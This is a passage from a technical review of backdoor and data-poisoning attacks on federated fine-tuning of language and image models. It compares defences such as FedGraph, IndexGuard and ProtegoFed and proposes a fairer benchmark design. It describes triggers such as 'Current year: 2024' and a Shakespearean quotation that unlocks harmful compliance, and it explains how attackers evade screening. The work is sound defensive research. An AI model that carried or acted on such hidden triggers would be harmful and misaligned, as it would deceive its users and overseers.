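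The share of poisoned data also predicts little when the training differs. With one affected client, 1% of Zhao, Hu and Liu's data was poisoned and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. Dogani and colleagues also poisoned 1% of the data, with two malicious clients out of ten, and their success rate approached 100% on both BERT and Llama-2-7B. But their trigger was a whole sentence, the target was a label, and each client trained harder in every round. In *FedGraph*'s experiments on LLaMA, by contrast, poisoning 8% of the data gave an average success rate of only 28% across five triggers, perhaps because training lasted for far fewer rounds. (The paper gives 20 rounds in one place and 10 in another.)

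### Clients that agree too much

Krum selects updates that lie close to their neighbours. When several malicious clients train the same backdoor, Krum can select their updates, because these may resemble each other more than honest updates do. Two recent defences check for this resemblance instead of for unusual individual updates.

*FedGraph* treats each client as a point in a network and links two clients when the directions of their updates are similar enough. It describes each client by how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the network. The server then uses a clustering algorithm to look for a group that contains more than half the clients, and ignores the clients outside it.

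In one of the paper's examples, the four malicious clients are all linked to each other and the six honest clients have no links, which fits the idea that malicious clients agree more. In the other example, the honest clients are also linked to each other, and they sit closer together in the network than the malicious clients do. The defence works there because the malicious clients are in the minority, whether or not they agree more.

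The main tests used LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Up to four of ten clients were malicious, and half of their data was poisoned. The five triggers were built from words and short phrases, such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024", with no syntax or style triggers. These are the results for LLaMA, averaged over the triggers:

| Target output | Plain averaging, no trigger | Plain averaging, trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
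|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 1% | 68% | 0% |
| A refusal | 0.4% | 61% | 7% |
| An answer to a harmful request | 44% | 47% | 7% |
| The wrong sentiment label | 45% | 72% | 41% |

FedGraph does not bring attack success below 10% in the last row, although the paper says it consistently does. But the model gave the target label about 40% of the time without the trigger too, so the trigger had lost its effect. In the row for harmful requests, the trigger made little difference even before the defence. The malicious clients had weakened the model's refusals in general, so most of the 47% is not due to a backdoor.

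The insult attack succeeded 74% of the time against FLAME, more often than with no defence. FLAME found about a fifth of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded about half the honest ones, while FedGraph found 95.5% and wrongly excluded 2.33%. The paper's test of ordinary performance is less convincing. It gives a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and about 256,000 with plain averaging. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 152,000 for Qwen and 32,000 for LLaMA. The undefended model did worse than that, so either it had broken down or the measurement was faulty.

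When only one client was malicious, its update had no other malicious updates to match, and FedGraph detected it 30% to 40% of the time while wrongly excluding about a tenth of the honest clients. The attack was also much weaker, succeeding about 10% of the time on average without a defence. In a test with three malicious clients and the "Current year: 2024" trigger, FedGraph detected only 17% of the malicious clients, and the attack still succeeded 34% of the time.

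With 50 clients, FedGraph lengthened a round by about 20%, from 3.15 to 3.78 seconds. Those rounds included only two local training steps, so the same delay would be a smaller share of a round with longer training. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. FedGraph also needs access to every client's update, which rules out secure aggregation.

Dogani and colleagues designed their defence, IndexGuard, to work with secure aggregation. Each client reports the positions of the $K$ parameters that changed most, but not the values. The server measures the overlap between clients $i$ and $j$ as

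$$\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{K}$$

where $S_i$ is the set of positions that client $i$ reports. If $K$ is 4 and two clients report positions {1, 4, 6, 9} and {1, 4, 7, 9}, their overlap is 75%. Like Dim-Krum, IndexGuard ignores most of the parameters, where chance variation could hide the backdoor. The server groups clients by overlap and excludes any minority group whose members overlap unusually strongly. Only the remaining clients take part in secure aggregation.

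The differences in overlap can be small. In a test with a biblical style trigger, malicious clients' overlaps with each other were between 28% and 41%, and honest clients' between 24% and 33%. Overlaps between a malicious and an honest client were between 20% and 29%. Grouping the clients was still enough to separate them. With 30 clients, six of them malicious, IndexGuard classified this share of clients correctly:

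| Trigger | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 100% |
| Syntax | 99.3% | 100% |
| Style | 100% | 99.3% |

Accepting every client would have scored 80%, so that is the baseline for judging the detection scores. Even against that baseline, the defence works across all four kinds of trigger. The fixed sentence was the easiest to catch, although in older models it got past Krum-style screening more easily than rare words did. On Llama-2-7B, IndexGuard kept attack success low throughout training, whereas attack success reached 100% without it. Clean accuracy on news topics fell from 69% to 65.1%, partly because the server also lost the excluded clients' clean data.

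IndexGuard added less than 0.2% to the time of a round for BERT and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but it relies on clients reporting their positions honestly. When malicious clients mixed in positions that looked benign, classification accuracy fell to between 71% and 78%, and the attack's success rate without the defence was 55% to 63%. Dogani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which attacks were stronger when the reports looked less benign. The reason for this trade-off is unclear, because a false report doesn't by itself change the update that the client submits.

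Their remedy is a cryptographic proof that the reported positions are correct. In the prototype, a client needed about four seconds to produce a proof covering only 32 private values, while a real adapter has millions. Even a valid proof wouldn't show that the client had trained on clean data.

Attackers can also use different triggers to avoid resembling each other. With three malicious clients out of ten, a shared sentence trigger reached almost 99% success by the ninth round. When each client used a different trigger, the average success rate after ten rounds was 33%. An extended version of IndexGuard still classified 90% to 100% of clients correctly in such cases. Neither IndexGuard nor FedGraph was tested on poisoned data spread over every client, and both assume that most clients are clean.

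### Recognising a harmful adapter

Instead of comparing clients with each other, a server could learn in advance what a harmful adapter looks like. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, train a simple classifier on labelled examples of harmless and harmful updates. Its input is the change in the first layer's $B$ matrices, scaled to a length of one, and its output is the probability $s$ that the update is malicious:

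$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a^\top x + c)}}$$

Here $x$ is the scaled update, and the classifier learns the weights $a$ and the constant $c$. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

The malicious clients in these experiments train on harmful questions and answers to make the model less safe in general. There is no trigger, so the results don't show whether the classifier would detect a backdoor. With three of ten clients malicious, Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to the following shares of harmful requests, according to a pattern-matching test and a judge model:

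| Training | Pattern matching | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 91% | 76% |
| Plain averaging | 52% | 15% |
| Multi-Krum | 60% | 21% |
| Three versions of Safe-FedLLM | 84–92% | 66–77% |

A client that trains only on harmful answers is easier for the classifier to detect than a backdoor attacker. It changes the adapter differently from an honest client at almost every training step, whereas a backdoor attacker may poison 5% of its data and train normally on the rest.

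The defence lengthened training from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The version that usually protected best also doubled memory use, because each client trains a second adapter only for the classifier to inspect. The server needs examples of the attack beforehand and a new classifier for each base model. Clients must start their adapters from the same random values as the adapters used to train the classifier, which Tao and colleagues admit may be difficult to guarantee.

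### Filtering the training data

Excluding clients cannot remove poison that all of them have. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, therefore have the clients filter their own data before training starts, with some help from the server:

1. Each client calculates the gradient that every training example produces in the last layer's $B$ matrix, and converts it into frequency components. Poisoned examples tend to stand out there because they push the model towards the same output.
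2. The client groups its examples by these components and sends the server the centre of its largest group.
3. The server groups the centres it receives, averages those in the largest group, and returns the result to all clients.
4. Each client groups its examples again with this average as a reference point, and trains only on those that fall into the same group as the reference.

The reference point matters because a single client may have too few examples to tell clean ones from poisoned ones. In a test with ten clients, each client ran an earlier filter, GraCeFul, on its own. The filter found only 49% of the examples poisoned with rare tokens, and the attack on Llama still succeeded 86% of the time.

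The main tests used 25 clients, each with 10% of its examples poisoned. On three of the four question-answering datasets, that meant about 20 poisoned examples out of 200 per client. These are the attack success rates averaged over the four datasets:

| Trigger | No defence | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | GraCeFul | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 94% | 92% | 97% | 21% | 0% |
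| Fixed sentence | 97% | 97% | 97% | 10% | 0% |
| Words in two parts of the prompt | 66% | 55% | 59% | 16% | 0% |
| Biblical style | 98% | 77% | 56% | 34% | 0% |

Without a defence, the biblical style worked as well as the rare tokens, so a trigger without a fixed form can survive the averaging of adapters when every client has some poisoned data. Trigger words placed in two parts of the prompt did worse on average because they succeeded only 21% and 48% of the time on two datasets, compared with 97% and 99% on the others. When the median was used as a defence, the biblical style still succeeded 56% of the time on average, but the results varied widely by dataset. The median failed on two datasets and reduced success to 9% and 22% on the other two, which is hard to explain when all clients have the same share of poisoned data.

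ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and barely affected clean accuracy. Filtering happens only once, but every client has to compute a separate gradient for each of its examples. The method also depends on clients cooperating, because a malicious client can keep its poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest combining ProtegoFed with a defence that screens updates.

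All four triggers had the same target output, a fixed sentence with a malicious link. The poisoned examples may have been easy to group because their answers ended in the same words, whatever the trigger. If each poisoned answer recommended a clinic in different words, as in the medical attack by Zhu and colleagues, the gradients would have less in common, and the filter might find fewer of the poisoned examples.

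## What would a fair test of transfer from images to language require?

Few experiments have tested image and text backdoors under the same conditions, and differences in models, attackers and scoring could explain many of the disagreements between papers. *BackFed* is a benchmark designed to remove these differences by running 14 attacks and 17 defences in one framework that covers both images and text.

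The paper's choice of models limits the comparison. The image models, ResNet-18 and LeNet, are both convolutional. The language models are an LSTM and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. ALBERT is the only transformer of the four, and all four have fewer than 20 million parameters. The main tables cover only images, and the few language results are in an appendix.

### Image attacks under equal conditions

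In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10 of 100 clients are malicious, and the server picks ten clients at random each round. A malicious client poisons 20 of every 64 training examples. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by another 300 rounds of honest training. A second set of experiments uses FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each of the 3,550 clients has one person's handwriting. These are the results with FedAvg, with lifespans counted in rounds above 50% success:

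| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, lifespan | FEMNIST, ASR | FEMNIST, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a trained generator (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |
| Optimised patch (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Unusual pictures | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Pattern split between attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |

Optimised triggers did best on CIFAR-10, but not all of their success came from the backdoor. IBA's trigger produced the target label up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had poisoned the model. The ranking also changed with the dataset. On FEMNIST, unusual pictures beat the optimised patch by more than 30 points, perhaps because small greyscale images leave an attacker little to optimise.

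The split pattern did much worse in the benchmark than in the study that introduced it. Each attacker trains with only a piece of the pattern, and in the original experiments all the attackers took part in the same rounds. When the server picks ten clients at random from a hundred, a round contains one malicious client on average, so the pieces seldom arrive together. In benchmark tests where all the attackers took part in the same rounds, the attack was stronger and lasted longer.

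Attacks designed to last, such as Neurotoxin, also worked better under the favourable assumption that all the malicious clients trained on the same data. When their data differed, the clients chose different parameters for the backdoor, and together these overlapped more with the parameters that honest clients change.

A higher server learning rate made the model learn the fixed pattern faster, but training by honest clients then erased it faster too. Two studies that use different rates could therefore measure different persistence even if their attacks were identical.

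### Errors in earlier experiments

Some earlier results also came from faulty code. Image software usually rescales pixel values before the model receives them. Most of the attacks that *BackFed* examined added the trigger after this step, although a real attacker would have to change the picture before it. A3FL's code allowed values from −2 to 2 where the valid range was 0 to 1, which let the attacker use patterns that no real picture could contain. Correcting this made the attack much less effective.

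Two other errors affected what the experiments measured. The code for an attack called 3DFed had a bug in the defence that the attack was meant to evade, so the defence missed malicious updates it might otherwise have caught. Neurotoxin's experiments used the same poisoned examples for training and testing, so the attack could have a high success rate because the model remembered those examples, even if it would not respond to new ones.

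Defence papers have similar problems. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 of them in *Decoding FL Defenses*. About 30% used only MNIST, on which even an undefended model resists attacks rather well, and about 40% used simplistic attacks. A defence that stops a weak attack on handwritten digits may give a language model no protection.

### Why the benchmark's language results don't settle the question

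*BackFed* reports attack success above 95% for both language models, and it stayed that high for 200 rounds after the attack. The fixed image pattern looked less durable, but it was planted by a very different attack. The malicious text clients poisoned all their examples instead of 31%, and scaled up their updates to replace the shared model. When malicious image clients scaled up their updates in a single round, the fixed pattern reached 99.4% success on CIFAR-10. Near-perfect success after model replacement is therefore weak evidence about whether text or images are easier to attack.

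The experiments tested each language model with only one sentence trigger and no defence. The next-word experiment used the trigger "pasta from Astoria tastes" with the target "delicious", the combination that had needed the smallest update of those Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried. The sentiment experiment used the target "positive". ALBERT's clean accuracy was 72.69%, so if it were equally accurate on both labels, it would label roughly a quarter of negative tweets positive even without an attack.

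### Does attack success rise with model size?

Since the benchmark's models are so small, its results would carry over to current language models only if size made little difference or had a predictable effect. Neither seems to be true. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many wrong labels in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also reports that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster on average. But one family, Gemma-2, probably showed the opposite trend.

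A newer set of experiments found no steady trend. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three models outside a federation. These are some of their attack success rates:

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a brand in any reply | 10% | 4% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
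| Add a line of code when the topic is Python | 1% | 69% | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Comply with harmful requests after a Shakespearean quotation | 4.5% | 84% | 96% | 64% |
| Run a malicious download after a trigger phrase | 16.6% | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Run a malicious download after a trigger phrase | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The largest model belongs to a different family, so only the two Llama models allow a fairly clean comparison by size. From the smaller to the larger, attack success rose in three rows, fell sharply in one and stayed the same in the last.

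The last row also obscures a difference between the two Llama models. With half the data poisoned, the smaller model ran the download for 5% of ordinary inputs and the larger one ran it for all of them, because it had learned the malicious behaviour without learning to limit it to inputs containing the trigger.

Studies of model size also differ in what they hold constant. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents nearly constant and gave larger models more clean text, so the poisoned share fell as model size rose. A study that gives every model the same dataset measures something different, because neither the number nor the share changes.

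### A proposed test

The following design is this reference's own proposal. None of the studies described so far meets all its conditions.

| Condition | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Transformers of the same size for images and text | The difference comes from the architecture or from model size. |
| The same training method and trainable layers | One attacker could change parameters that the other could not. |
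| Equal poisoning budgets | One attacker had more clients, examples or training. |
| Text triggers at all five levels | A result about rare words passes for a result about text. |
| Both classification and generation | The difference comes from the output, not the input. |
| Clients whose data differ naturally | An artificial split made honest updates unusually similar or different. |
| Target rates without the trigger and without the attack | Ordinary mistakes or the trigger's own meaning produced the target. |
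| Near-miss triggers | The model responds to a broader pattern than the intended trigger. |
| Persistence measured from the same starting success | One backdoor lasted longer only because it began stronger. |
| Defences compared at equal loss of clean accuracy | One model faced a stricter defence. |

ViT-Base and BERT-Base would be a practical pair for classification, since both have 12 layers and represent each token with 768 numbers. Their pretraining should match too. For example, both could be trained to fill in hidden parts of their inputs. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests images, text and tables in one framework, but uses convolutional networks for images and transformers for text, so a difference between its image and text results could come from either the data or the model.

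BERT's table of word embeddings has no counterpart in a ViT, so no pair of models can match exactly. Researchers could run the text experiments twice, once with the table frozen and once with it trainable. If rare-word backdoors lasted longer only with a trainable table, that would support the explanation that they last because the table's rows for rare words are seldom updated. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with LoRA. Li and colleagues could not effectively implant the download backdoor with LoRA and had to train all the weights, although the original study had used adapters on larger models.

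A ViT classifier doesn't write text, so a test of generation needs a different setup. One option is to use a model that answers questions about pictures. The attacker puts the trigger in the picture in one run and in the question in another, and aims for the same reply in both, so the model, target output and scoring rule stay the same. This wouldn't replace the first comparison, because a picture passes through an image encoder before it reaches the language model.

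### What counts as an equal budget

To give the attacker an equal budget in the image and language tests, malicious clients should take part equally often in both, train for the same number of steps, and obey the same limit on update length relative to honest clients. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* reports a very strong correlation between the number of training steps and the attack's effect, so the number of steps can't be left to each dataset's usual settings.

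Poisoned examples are harder to equalise when clients hold different amounts of data. Suppose an image client has 500 pictures and a text client has 5,000 messages. If each has 50 poisoned examples, these make up 10% of the image client's data and 1% of the text client's. If 10% of each client's data is poisoned, the text client has 500 poisoned examples and the image client has 50. Since it isn't clear whether the number or the share matters more in a federation, the experiment should match the number in one run and the share in another.

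A fair test should also put equal effort into designing the image and text triggers. Comparing an optimised image patch with the word "cf" would measure the value of optimisation as much as the difference between images and words. The test should compare fixed patches with fixed words and optimised patches with optimised words. Because the text triggers span five levels, the image triggers should include not only patches but also faint noise and natural features, like the unusual pictures in BackFed.

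Clients' data should also differ in comparable ways across the two tasks. Researchers often create these differences by drawing each client's label proportions from a Dirichlet distribution. This method doesn't apply directly to next-word prediction, which has no topic or sentiment labels to distribute. Grouping pictures by photographer and messages by writer would suit both tasks better. Even so, updates from honest clients may vary more for text than for images, so researchers should measure this variation and report the backdoor's strength relative to it.

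### What the trigger does without the backdoor

A text trigger can change a classifier's answer even if nobody has poisoned the model. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured this by giving the same triggered texts to a clean model and a poisoned one. These are their results for BERT on SST-2:

| Trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference in points |
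|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Syntax | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Biblical style | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
| Poetic style | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Shakespearean style | 85.03% | 91.24% | 6.21 |

All the poisoned models look about equally vulnerable, but most of the style attacks' success did not depend on poisoning. Shen and colleagues found that some rewritten texts had changed meaning and that others, about a fifth of the poetic ones, were unlike anything in the training data. The rate of success without poisoning varied between datasets. For offensive posts, the syntax trigger produced the target only 3.76% of the time in a clean BERT.

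Shen and colleagues propose the difference in the last column as a better measure of a backdoor. It does have a ceiling, since an attack can't add more than 20 points if the clean model already gives the target 80% of the time. If $a$ is the poisoned model's rate and $b$ the clean model's, one can also compute

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

which is the share of the remaining texts that the poisoning converted, assuming that it didn't turn any texts away from the target. For the biblical style, this gives 74%. Poisoning therefore had a considerable effect on the texts it could still change, even though it added only 15 points overall. A fair comparison should give both rates, from which readers can work out either measure.

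A fair test also needs rates on untriggered inputs. In the harmful-request experiment by Li and colleagues, the smaller Llama model complied 84% of the time when the Shakespearean quotation was present and 78% when it was absent, a difference of only six points. In the larger model, the rates were 96% and 10%, so the trigger made a difference of 86 points.

Tests on ordinary inputs may still miss a backdoor that is too broad, so near-miss triggers, which closely resemble the real one, are also needed. Li and colleagues tested the Python backdoor this way by asking about other topics of the same kind, which set it off in at most 1.5% of cases. A near-miss for a sentence trigger could name a different film, and one for a patch could change its colour. For a syntactic trigger, it could be another template that also starts with a subordinate clause.

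### Measuring persistence and defences

The usual lifespan measure can mislead when backdoors start at different strengths. Backdoors using unusual pictures averaged 46.6% success on CIFAR-10 when the attack ended. This was already below the 50% threshold, so their lifespan was zero even though they might not have faded at all. The benchmark's developers nevertheless conclude that such backdoors generally persist longer than those using fixed patterns, which fits the lifespans on FEMNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

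A better test would stop each attack when it reached, say, 90% success on new triggered examples. Honest clients would then train for the same number of steps per round in both federations, with the same server learning rate. The researchers would count the rounds until half the difference in success rate between the attacked model and an unattacked one had disappeared. They should track the backdoors long enough for most to reach that point, since several in the benchmark outlasted its 300 rounds.

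Defences are hard to test fairly because almost any backdoor disappears if the server damages the model enough. One rule in BackFed reverses the direction of parameter changes that too few clients agree on. It cut the success rate of the A3FL attack on FEMNIST from 60.1% to 0.2%. But when the developers trained an image classifier from scratch with this rule and no attacker, clean accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg.

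Defences should therefore give up the same share of the gain from federated training in the image and text experiments. Suppose training raises an image classifier's accuracy from 60% to 80%. A defence that leaves it at 79% gives up 5% of the gain. If training lowers a text model's loss from 4.0 to 3.0, a defence that gives up the same share leaves the loss at 3.05. Researchers could tune each defence to the chosen share with no attacker present, and only then compare attack success. They would have to report separately any defence that can't reach that share.

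The server should also have the same information in every test. Multi-Krum was the best detector in BackFed's CIFAR-10 experiments, but BackFed gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

### A few organisations or many phones

One federation can't represent every use of the method. Consider ten hospitals with one malicious member, and 100,000 phones of which 100 are malicious:

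| | Hospitals | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients chosen per round | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that a round includes a malicious client | 100% | 9.5% |
| Average malicious share of the updates | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average gap before the same client returns | none | 1,000 rounds |

The chance that a round includes a malicious phone is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10%, so a backdoor on the phones has to survive about ten rounds between malicious updates. The malicious hospital can renew its backdoor in every round, so persistence matters only after the hospital leaves. The server also receives updates from each hospital often enough to build a record of suspicious behaviour, which it can hardly do for a phone that returns after 1,000 rounds.

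Chen and colleagues argue that many studies give attackers unrealistic access. They calculate that if ten of 100 clients take part in each round, an attacker would need to control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance that one particular client is chosen for all five. If ten clients are malicious, the chance that each of five successive rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

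Chen and colleagues then tested attacks with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, random client selection, and devices and connections that varied between clients. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles. Results were much less consistent on tables of purchases and hospital records, and more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. They therefore recommend reporting the average and spread of attack success over the last tenth of training, along with clean accuracy. However, their realistic setting changed the clients' data, devices and connections at the same time, so the experiments don't show which mattered most.

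*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) similarly concludes that earlier findings about robustness don't carry over directly to deployed systems, where the server picks a very small fraction of clients each round. But its experiments cover attacks that damage the whole model, so backdoors need a separate test.

The hospital and phone versions of the test should both include images and text. Otherwise researchers might compare ViTs on phones with large language models in hospitals, and mistake a difference between the federations for one between images and language. The hospitals would probably share adapters of a large language model, and the phones would probably train much smaller models. Both versions should include plain FedAvg as a baseline, because seven of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer no specific defence against poisoning.
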